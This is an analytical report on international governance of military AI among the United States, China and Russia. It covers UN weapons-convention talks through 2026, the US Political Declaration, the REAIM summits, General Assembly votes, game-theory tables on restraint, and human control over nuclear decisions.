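Chinese officials call the next form of war "intelligentized". In such a war, AI would connect sensors, commanders and unmanned weapons so closely that a force could find and strike targets faster than its enemy could react. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. According to Qi, Xi has repeatedly called for faster progress towards it as part of his plan to make the People's Liberation Army (PLA) a world-class force by the middle of the century.

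At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned combat aircraft and large underwater drones. The parade did not show how reliable they are or how much they can do without an operator. Qi says that China, like the United States, has already built AI into many weapons and is exploring software that combines intelligence from many sources to help commanders decide.

China has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive. Its main official text is a position paper on regulating military AI, which it submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. The paper asks all countries, and major powers in particular, to:

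- develop military AI prudently and not seek absolute military advantage
- keep weapons under human control and make sure that people can stop them
- hold humans responsible for what the weapons do
- restrict the use of immature technology that could cause serious harm

The paper also supports international rules, ideally agreed through the UN, but it does not specify what human control requires, which Chinese officials must review a weapon or what happens if a commander ignores the principles. The call not to seek absolute advantage would constrain the leading power most, so American readers may see it as an attempt to slow the United States down.

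China has also defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly in the UN talks. A weapon counts only if, among other things, it operates without any human intervention and cannot be stopped once started. A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch would not count. China can therefore support a ban without giving up much that it is likely to build.

#### Who speaks for China

The arms control department of China's foreign ministry and the country's disarmament ambassador handle military AI in international talks. China's latest white paper on arms control groups AI with outer space and cyberspace as areas that need new international rules. China thus treats military AI partly as a disarmament issue for many countries to discuss, and not only as a matter between militaries.

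The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so the foreign ministry diplomats who write China's military AI principles have no authority over the units that would have to follow them. Foreign governments would learn more from a Chinese commitment if PLA officers helped to negotiate it and could explain which orders they had changed.

#### Why China resists transparency

Chinese officials have long argued that transparency favours the stronger side. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States, so it relies more on hiding its weapons so that it can retaliate. If both countries revealed how they move and protect their missiles, the United States might learn how to destroy much of China's force, while China could do little with the same information about the United States. AI strengthens this concern because it can combine pieces of information that look harmless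 on their own.

Secrecy also carries risks for China, since American planners may assume the worst. The argument for secrecy is weaker for information about accidents, because China could report that an unmanned boat had lost contact with its operator without revealing anything about its missiles.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, includes two Tsinghua University experts' views on what China might accept. Sun Chenghao expects little transparency about nuclear forces in the near term and would rather build on agreed principles than rush into military talks or technical cooperation. Xiao Qian supports better communication about major AI incidents. Both write as scholars, not on behalf of the government.

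### Russia

The war in Ukraine is giving Russia experience with unmanned weapons that neither the United States nor China can match. In June 2025 Putin said that Russia was forming a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. A witness told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that a specialised Russian drone command hunts artillery and supplies behind Ukrainian lines, and argued that organisation gave Russia as much of an advantage as technology did.

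Human pilots still fly most of the drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine, but Russia is adding AI. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets using an onboard computer. This account comes from Russia's enemy. Captured parts can show what a drone is equipped to do, but not how often it attacks without a human choosing the target.

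Russia argues in its statements to the UN, including a 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, that existing international law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that there is no convincing case for new limits. It adds that such weapons can perform some tasks more accurately than a human operator, which could reduce mistakes. Russia accepts that human control is important, but it wants each state to decide what form that control takes and says that direct control by an operator should not be the only option.

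Existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But the laws of war mainly concern who and what a force may attack, and a lawful attack, such as bombing a radar that also warns of nuclear strikes, can still cause escalation. These laws also don't cover how two countries at peace should handle a collision between their drones.

Russia also fears falling behind. In 2017 Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that nobody should gain a monopoly. New limits could help Russia by restraining richer rivals, but they could also restrict weapons that it relies on in Ukraine.

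#### The Perimeter system

Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, is a Soviet system for ordering nuclear retaliation after an attack has destroyed the country's leadership or its normal communications. It entered service in 1985. Its main components are missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. These missiles fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

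In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter was on combat duty and could send launch orders when other channels failed. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved Perimeter, but warned that few missiles might be left to launch by the time it was needed.

The best account of how it works comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems. He described these steps:

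1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the leadership, authority passes to a small crew in a protected bunker.
5. The crew decides whether to launch the transmitter missiles.

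This makes Perimeter semi-automatic. Yarynich said the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, and the evidence does not support the popular story that a computer can start a nuclear war on its own. Russia has not published how the current version works, so outsiders do not know whether the crew's role has changed or the system now uses AI. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, invoked the "Dead Hand" in an online dispute with Trump in 2025 but revealed nothing about how it works.

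If Yarynich's account still holds, an accidental cyberattack that cut Russia's command links would meet only one of the conditions for passing launch authority to Perimeter's crew. Russia could keep Perimeter and still promise that humans will decide on nuclear use, because people switch it on and launch its missiles.

### Why each side hesitates to hold back first

The three governments could fail to agree to hold back certain kinds of military AI even if doing so would make them all safer. An example with invented numbers shows why. The United States and China each decide whether to build a risky system, such as AI that tracks the other side's mobile missiles. Outcomes better than an arms race in which both build it get positive numbers, and worse outcomes get negative ones.

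| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 2, China 2 | US −2, China 1 |
| **United States builds** | US 1, China −2 | US 0, China 0 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But if China builds, the United States is better off building too (0 instead of −2), and the same is true for China. With these numbers, Washington should hold back only if it thinks China is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If *p* is that likelihood, holding back is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and building is worth *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3.

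Inspections could help by raising each side's confidence in the other, but they would not be enough if each side wanted a lead more than mutual restraint. If being the only one to build were worth 3 instead of 1, each country would build regardless of what it expected the other to do. Qi suspects this is closer to the real situation, because both countries want AI to shift the military balance in their favour, not merely preserve it. He warns that they could win the race but become less secure.

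#### How measures against accidents differ

A measure aimed only at accidents lets both countries keep building. Suppose each can make its unmanned boats stop when they lose contact. This costs the country that does it 1, but fewer collisions are worth 2 to each side. A hotline also costs each country 1 to staff. It is worth 4 to each if both answer it and nothing if only one does. The table gives the results for one country, compared with neither country acting:

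| | Both act | Only this country acts | Only the rival acts | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a weapon | 2 | −2 | 1 | 67% |
| Make boats stop safely | 3 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Staff a hotline | 3 | −1 | 0 | 25% |

Each country should fix its boats even if it is sure the other will not. The hotline requires some trust, but much less than holding back a weapon does, because if a country's rival does not answer, the country loses only the cost of staffing the line.

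This result depends on the measure having only a small military disadvantage. If stopping when they lost contact made the boats easy to defeat by jamming, the disadvantage might be 3 instead of 1. Each country would then prefer to leave its own boats unchanged and benefit from the other's caution, although both would be better off if both adopted the measure. Militaries are therefore more likely to accept such a rule in peacetime than in war.

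Measures against accidents could also make an arms race easier to continue by making it less dangerous. In the first table, if these measures raised the value of both countries building from 0 to 1, each would need to be 75% confident, instead of 67%, that the other would hold back before doing so itself. But a country that keeps small promises for several years may give its rival more reason to trust it to keep a large one.

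#### Adding a third country

With three countries, Washington has to judge both Beijing and Moscow. Suppose holding back is worthwhile only if both of them also hold back, and Washington gives each an independent 70% chance of doing so. A 70% chance was high enough in the first example, but the chance that both hold back is only 49% (0.7 × 0.7). To reach the first example's threshold, Washington would need to be about 82% confident in each.

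A deal between the United States and China could fail because of something Russia does, since a system that the United States builds to find Russian mobile missiles could also help it find Chinese ones. Equal limits would suit China less than the United States or Russia, while the United States might want limits that take account of Russia and China together.

A third country also makes it harder to establish who caused an incident. If an AI agent breaks into an American command network, China may be innocent but unable to prove that Russia was responsible. Measures against accidents avoid some of these problems. Safer American boats would reduce collisions whatever China and Russia did, and any two of the countries could open a hotline without the third.

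## International talks and declarations on military AI since 2014

Governments have discussed military AI in four main international processes since 2014. Most of these governments want to protect civilians in war rather than prevent escalation between nuclear powers. But a rule that weapons must behave predictably, or that people must be able to stop them, would serve both aims.

| Process | Who takes part | How it reaches decisions | Legal force |
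|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 member states, including all three powers | Consensus | A new protocol would bind the states that accept it |
| Political Declaration | States that endorse an American text | Each state decides for itself | None |
| REAIM summits | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Each government decides whether to endorse the outcome | None |
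| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Resolutions are recommendations |

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it.

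The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. This keeps the major military powers taking part. South Korea and India gave their participation as a reason to continue the talks in this forum, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

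In 2023 the members asked the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same text. The group met for 30 days over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a single draft and revised it after each round. In September 2025 delegates were still debating which weapons the text should cover and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubted that treaty negotiations would begin before the end of 2026.

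#### The experts' report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report describes what makes a weapon a lethal autonomous weapon, which the group had never managed to agree on. It also requires human judgment and control to ensure that the use of such weapons complies with the law, and lists ways to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

The United States and Russia weakened the text before accepting it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons or ethical considerations, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a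 similar Washington Post account, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

Those four omitted properties matter for escalation as well as for civilians. A weapon that behaves unpredictably may hit a target nobody chose, and a government without a traceable record of what happened would struggle to prove the strike was an accident. The report still contains a weaker safeguard. In den Bosch said its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

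#### What the three powers want

*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States preferred something like guidelines over a treaty and argued that humanitarian law already provides a framework. Russia, India and Turkey hold a similar view. The United States also formally asked at least six countries for their support on the draft.

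At the preparatory meeting, the American delegation praised the report and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies and when a state should review a weapon it has modified. It also suggested, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. Such exchanges would not limit any state's forces, but a Chinese officer who knew how American commanders supervise their drones would be less likely to misread what the drones do.

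Russia told the same meeting that the CCW, where it has a veto, was the best place to discuss the subject and that taking it elsewhere would be counterproductive. It also said that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions", meaning that the talks should not turn into negotiations.

China's position is less clear. The *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", once states had agreed on a working description of the weapons and on what the rules would cover. In a working paper the following month, China (2025) called for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". The experts' report of September 2026 partly met China's first condition, since it contains a description that every member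 accepted. China welcomed the report but did not then call for treaty negotiations.

The Chinese definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, which China set out in 2018 and developed in 2022, has five parts:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. It works without human intervention or control for the whole of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of conditions and targets.
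5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The fourth condition alone would exclude most weapons a military might want, because a commander has little use for one that strikes regardless of target. China also limited its 2018 support for a ban to the use of such weapons, not their development.

A narrow ban can still succeed. In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, China and Russia all later joined it. The protocol left militaries free to use lasers for range-finding and guidance. A ban based on China's definition would be similarly easy to accept, but it would not cover the drones and ships that are most likely to cause an incident.

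#### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, 70 of them members of the convention. Those 70 were a majority of the 128 members, but the convention does not make decisions by majority vote.

The conference stalled on its first morning when Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The objection prevented members from adopting an agenda, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The Mexican newspaper Excélsior had reported before the conference, in *Los países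 enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, that Moscow wanted to stop the European Union from denouncing the war itself. The dispute forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The delegates then spent the last two days weakening a proposal to negotiate a treaty. The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, whose employer, Lex International, campaigns for one:

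| Stage | Proposal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" | Possibly just more discussion |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly a restatement of existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | No longer clearly a treaty |
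| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal force left open |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | No promise to negotiate or to prohibit anything |

Løvold reports that Russia rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version, and that its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" but did not name the countries.

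The United States also resisted a treaty, but in October it had proposed a five-year process to write a non-binding instrument. The outcome was closer to the American position than to the Russian one, because the members agreed to write a text.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". However, she regretted that the members had not reviewed how states were applying the convention, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The procedural dispute therefore also harmed the convention's existing work.

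Russia resisted a protocol even though it could have let others write one and then refused to join. One likely reason is that other governments could use a protocol to judge Russia's weapons even if Russia never signed it. Another is that Russia was already quarrelling with European governments over Ukraine and had little reason to help them. The first reason suggests that Moscow takes international norms more seriously than it admits.

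### The Political Declaration

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. The US government wrote the text, consulted other governments and invited them to endorse it. Those governments could decline to endorse the declaration but could not veto it.

The declaration covers all military AI, so unlike the CCW talks it applies to the decision-support systems that could mislead a commander. Its ten measures include commitments that bear directly on accidents:

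- Senior officials should oversee uses of AI that could have serious consequences.
- Staff should understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias.
- Each system should have a clearly defined purpose, and the military should test it for that purpose throughout its life.
- The military should be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

The rules are sensible, but the declaration does not provide for inspections or require states to report what they have done. The rules also closely resemble existing Pentagon policy, so the United States has to change little to follow them. The government audit of Pentagon AI projects described earlier shows how weak such promises can be in practice.

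In March 2024 the endorsing states met in Maryland and set up working groups to help each other apply the declaration's measures. In May 2026 CNAS counted 54 supporters besides the United States. Most are American allies and partners, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed the declaration.

Its standing under President Trump is unclear. His administration does not appear to have withdrawn American support, and CNAS suggested that Trump and Xi could "refresh these principles" and have their militaries work out the details. But the United States refused to endorse a similar international text in February 2026, and a White House memorandum that June cancelled President Biden's main guidance on military AI. American officers may still follow most of the measures, because they overlap with Pentagon rules, but the administration seems less interested in persuading other countries to follow them.

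China might also be reluctant to adopt an American document it did not help write. If the two governments put the same measures into a new joint text, China could accept them without appearing to join an American-led group.

### The REAIM summits

The Dutch and South Korean governments started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. At the end of each summit, the hosts publish a text that governments may endorse. As with the Political Declaration, a government can refuse without preventing others from endorsing the text.

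| Summit | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended but did not endorse | Not invited |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Attended but did not endorse | Attended but did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About 60 governments endorsed a "Call to Action" in The Hague. They asked states to use military AI responsibly, in line with international law and without undermining international stability, and encouraged them to write national policies. The document is the vaguest of the REAIM texts and the only one that both the United States and China have supported.

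The Seoul "Blueprint for Action" was more specific, calling for legal reviews, testing, suitable human involvement, and human control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. About 60 governments endorsed it. China did not, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul commitment is broader because it also covers actions that inform the decision. Even so, China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint did not reliably indicate what it would accept in a direct agreement with the United States.

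In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed 20 principles on military AI. The principles affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They also encouraged states to share information about their oversight where national security allowed. Supporters included Canada, France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine.

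The United States and China both endorsed a REAIM text in 2023, but neither endorsed one in 2026. Support probably fell partly because the texts became more detailed and partly because the Trump administration was more suspicious of international rules on AI than the Biden administration had been. The summits can still help officials and engineers from rival countries meet, but they exclude Russia, one of the three countries whose weapons matter most.

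### UN General Assembly resolutions

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and no state has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee considers disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly votes on them, usually a few weeks later. The resolutions show what most governments want but do not oblige any of them to act.

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and Russia against. In 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States joined Russia in opposing the resolution, and China abstained.

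The First Committee voted again on 29 October 2026, this time on a call to negotiate an instrument. It approved the text by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Of the three largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained again. Israel, Belarus and North Korea also voted against. The Straits Times reported that Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's policy as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Abstaining lets China avoid blame for blocking a treaty without having to help write one.

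A separate set of UN General Assembly resolutions covers military AI more broadly. The Netherlands and South Korea, which began the REAIM summits, proposed the first in 2024. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, particularly on uses other than autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States and China voted in favour, while Russia and North Korea voted against. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up that arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026, as well as a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems.

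These broader resolutions come closest to addressing the causes of escalation, because they include intelligence and decision support, but their requests are also the most limited. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Bad intelligence from one AI system, for example, may lead a commander to launch a drone that selects its own target. Diplomats can more easily overlook that connection when the talks are separate.

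The Assembly could also start treaty negotiations itself. It took a similar step in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. The Assembly then adopted the treaty by majority vote. A state's first position on a treaty can change. China abstained in that vote but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but Trump announced in 2019 that the country would not become a party.

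### Can norms form without the three powers?

By late 2026, these processes had given governments a shared vocabulary. Every CCW member, including the three powers, had accepted a description of lethal autonomous weapons and the principle of human judgment and control. American and Chinese officials could use that language in direct talks without first arguing over every term. But the processes had created no new legal obligations on military AI for the United States, China or Russia.

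Supporters of a treaty reply that the majority does not have to wait. Løvold argues that states that want to protect people from AI weapons must now look outside the CCW. If enough countries banned certain weapons, those weapons might become harder to buy, sell or defend in public, even for a country that never joined the ban. Some states that use advanced drones might also be willing to accept limits. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

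South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, warned at the preparatory meeting that moving the talks could deepen divisions. At the Review Conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority", according to HeadTopics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*.

The effort to ban anti-personnel landmines is the best test of the supporters' argument. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed only on modest new restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. More than 160 have joined, but the United States, China and Russia have not. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. More than 100 states have joined the resulting 2008 treaty, but none of the three powers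 has.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon has almost stopped. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions also influenced the United States, which has not joined them. In 2014 President Obama limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula and said he wanted to bring the country closer to the Mine Ban Treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate.

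These effects were weaker when governments felt threatened. Trump lifted Obama's limit on mines in 2020. Biden restored the limit in 2022, but sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided in 2025 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty.

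Military AI would be harder to ban in this way. A mine is a physical object with a narrow purpose, and an army can give it up more easily than software it uses for intelligence, navigation and air defence. Mine-clearance teams and doctors could also show what mines did to civilians. After a drone strike, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person or a computer chose the target, so they would struggle to shame a government for breaking the norm.

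Suppliers might still respond to public pressure, as Textron did. But under the White House memorandum, an American supplier that adopted the treaty's rules might lose its contracts to a less cautious competitor.

The larger difficulty is preventing escalation between the three powers. A mine ban protects people in a member state even if China never joins, because that state has fewer mines in its own fields. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would do much less to prevent an American drone from colliding with a Chinese one if neither country had signed it.

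The United States, China and Russia all joined the less ambitious CCW protocol of 1996, which requires many mines to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Russia's conduct in Ukraine shows that such rules can do little to protect civilians in a major war. But under the protocol, rivals accepted a technical safeguard on a weapon they refused to give up. A rule requiring unmanned boats to stop when they lose contact would work in much the same way.

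## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear and other major military decisions

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised that AI would not take over their decisions about nuclear weapons. Britain's defence AI policy, issued that June, guaranteed "human political control" of its nuclear weapons regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems. That summer the three governments promised, in a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise in October and applied it to decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it.

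In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, urged China and Russia to make a similar statement. China did so six months later, in narrower terms. After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House reported that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry reported the same commitment. The two governments did not sign a joint text, but each can hold the other to what it published.

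Experts in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had already agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, according to Brookings (2025).

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi may have extended the principle beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The evidence comes from one American official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement to CNBC the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

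- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are different commitments. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a single drone's choice of target, while a rule about major actions would not. A rule about launching an operation would cover the order to start a bombing campaign but not the thousands of strikes that might follow. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who is only told what the software is about to do is arguably involved.

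The Chinese account differs again, presenting human control of AI as Xi's view and not as something the leaders agreed. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. China's embassy in Washington used nearly the same words, according to ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Xi had already called for human control of AI at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026).

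| Statement | What humans must control | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | A joint paper |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching accounts from both governments |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 2026, American version | "Major military actions" | Bessent's interview |
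| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, 2026, Chinese version | AI in general | Chinese official accounts |

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

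Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment, or Xi may have made one that China chose not to publish. Such a commitment would fit China's stated position. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, so he was also criticising the United States.

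Even Bessent's version would not cover many of the ways a crisis could start. The planned boarding of a Chinese ship in spring 2026 would have complied, because officers planned the operation and decided to launch it. A collision between two drones or an AI agent's intrusion into a network would probably not count as a major military action until the other side responded.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help officials decide which military decisions count as major. Officials cannot sensibly reserve every decision for humans, since a ship's defensive guns may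 have to fire at an incoming missile before anyone can approve the shot.

### What the nuclear pledge covers

The Lima statement is clearer than the Shenzhen understanding because using a nuclear weapon is a distinct act that a leader has to order. But the order comes near the end of a process in which many people and machines determine what the leader knows and which choices the leader has.

The following timeline shows how AI could influence that process. It is loosely based on the American system, with invented timings. In it, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and the country under attack wants to be able to launch its own missiles before they are destroyed.

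| Minutes after launch | Step | What AI could do | Covered by the Lima statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Satellites detect heat | Decide whether it comes from a missile or something harmless | No |
| 2–7 | Officers compare satellite and radar data | Combine the data and estimate how likely an attack is | No |
| 7–10 | Staff prepare options | Select targets, predict the enemy's response and rank the options | No |
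| 10–22 | The leader decides | Summarise the evidence and answer questions | Yes, but not the quality of the advice |
| 22–25 | Staff send the order | Choose a route through damaged networks and check that the order is genuine | Unclear |
| 25–30 | Crews launch | Update targets or reassign them between missiles | Unclear |

Suppose an AI program classifies the heat from an oil fire as five missiles. A second program, given that classification, interprets faint radar echoes as confirmation. A planning program then offers three retaliatory strikes but not the option of waiting, because its designers built it to propose only military responses. The leader hears that an attack is 97% likely, asks two questions and picks the smallest strike. A human has made the decision to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima statement requires, but the programs led the leader to believe that an attack was under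 way and limited the options to three strikes.

Under the 2022 wording, the first three steps count as "informing" the decision and the last two as "executing" it, so people would have to control anything critical in those steps. In September 2024, China declined to endorse the Seoul text on military AI, which had similarly broad language, so Beijing may have agreed to the Lima statement partly because it was narrower. The narrow wording also lets both countries keep the promise while automating more of the process. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of SIPRI called the statement an important point of convergence but saw signs that both were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

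A false alarm in 1983 shows why the earlier steps matter. A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the computer rated the alarm as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles and ground radars had not detected any. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons, so a military could replace an officer in his position with software and still keep the Lima promise. The 2022 wording would rule this out if his judgement counted as a critical action.

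That does not mean human control of every step is safer. Software could recognise reflected sunlight more consistently than a tired officer, and a faster assessment would leave the leader more time to think. In 1979 a training simulation appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and officers ruled it out by checking the satellites and radars directly. In both cases, it helped that a person could check separate evidence and was free to disbelieve the computer. A government could use AI to interpret satellite images and still preserve those conditions.

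American policy on these steps has become less clear. The 2026 White House memorandum cancelled Biden's guidance on keeping humans involved in actions critical to nuclear decisions. But Congress stated as policy in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders or the checks that such orders are genuine. That statement deals mainly with the last two steps and offers less reassurance about the information the president receives beforehand.

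### What officials could add to the pledge

China raised AI as a general area for cooperation with the United States in October 2025, but shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two countries had not discussed it further, according to CNAS. CNAS wanted the leaders to reaffirm human control and then hand the subject of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. In Beijing, the leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, as Xiao and colleagues note. Outside experts have suggested several additions that such talks could make to the Lima statement.

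#### A shared definition of human control

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together. He warns that otherwise both could use the phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times. He and Sisson published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026.

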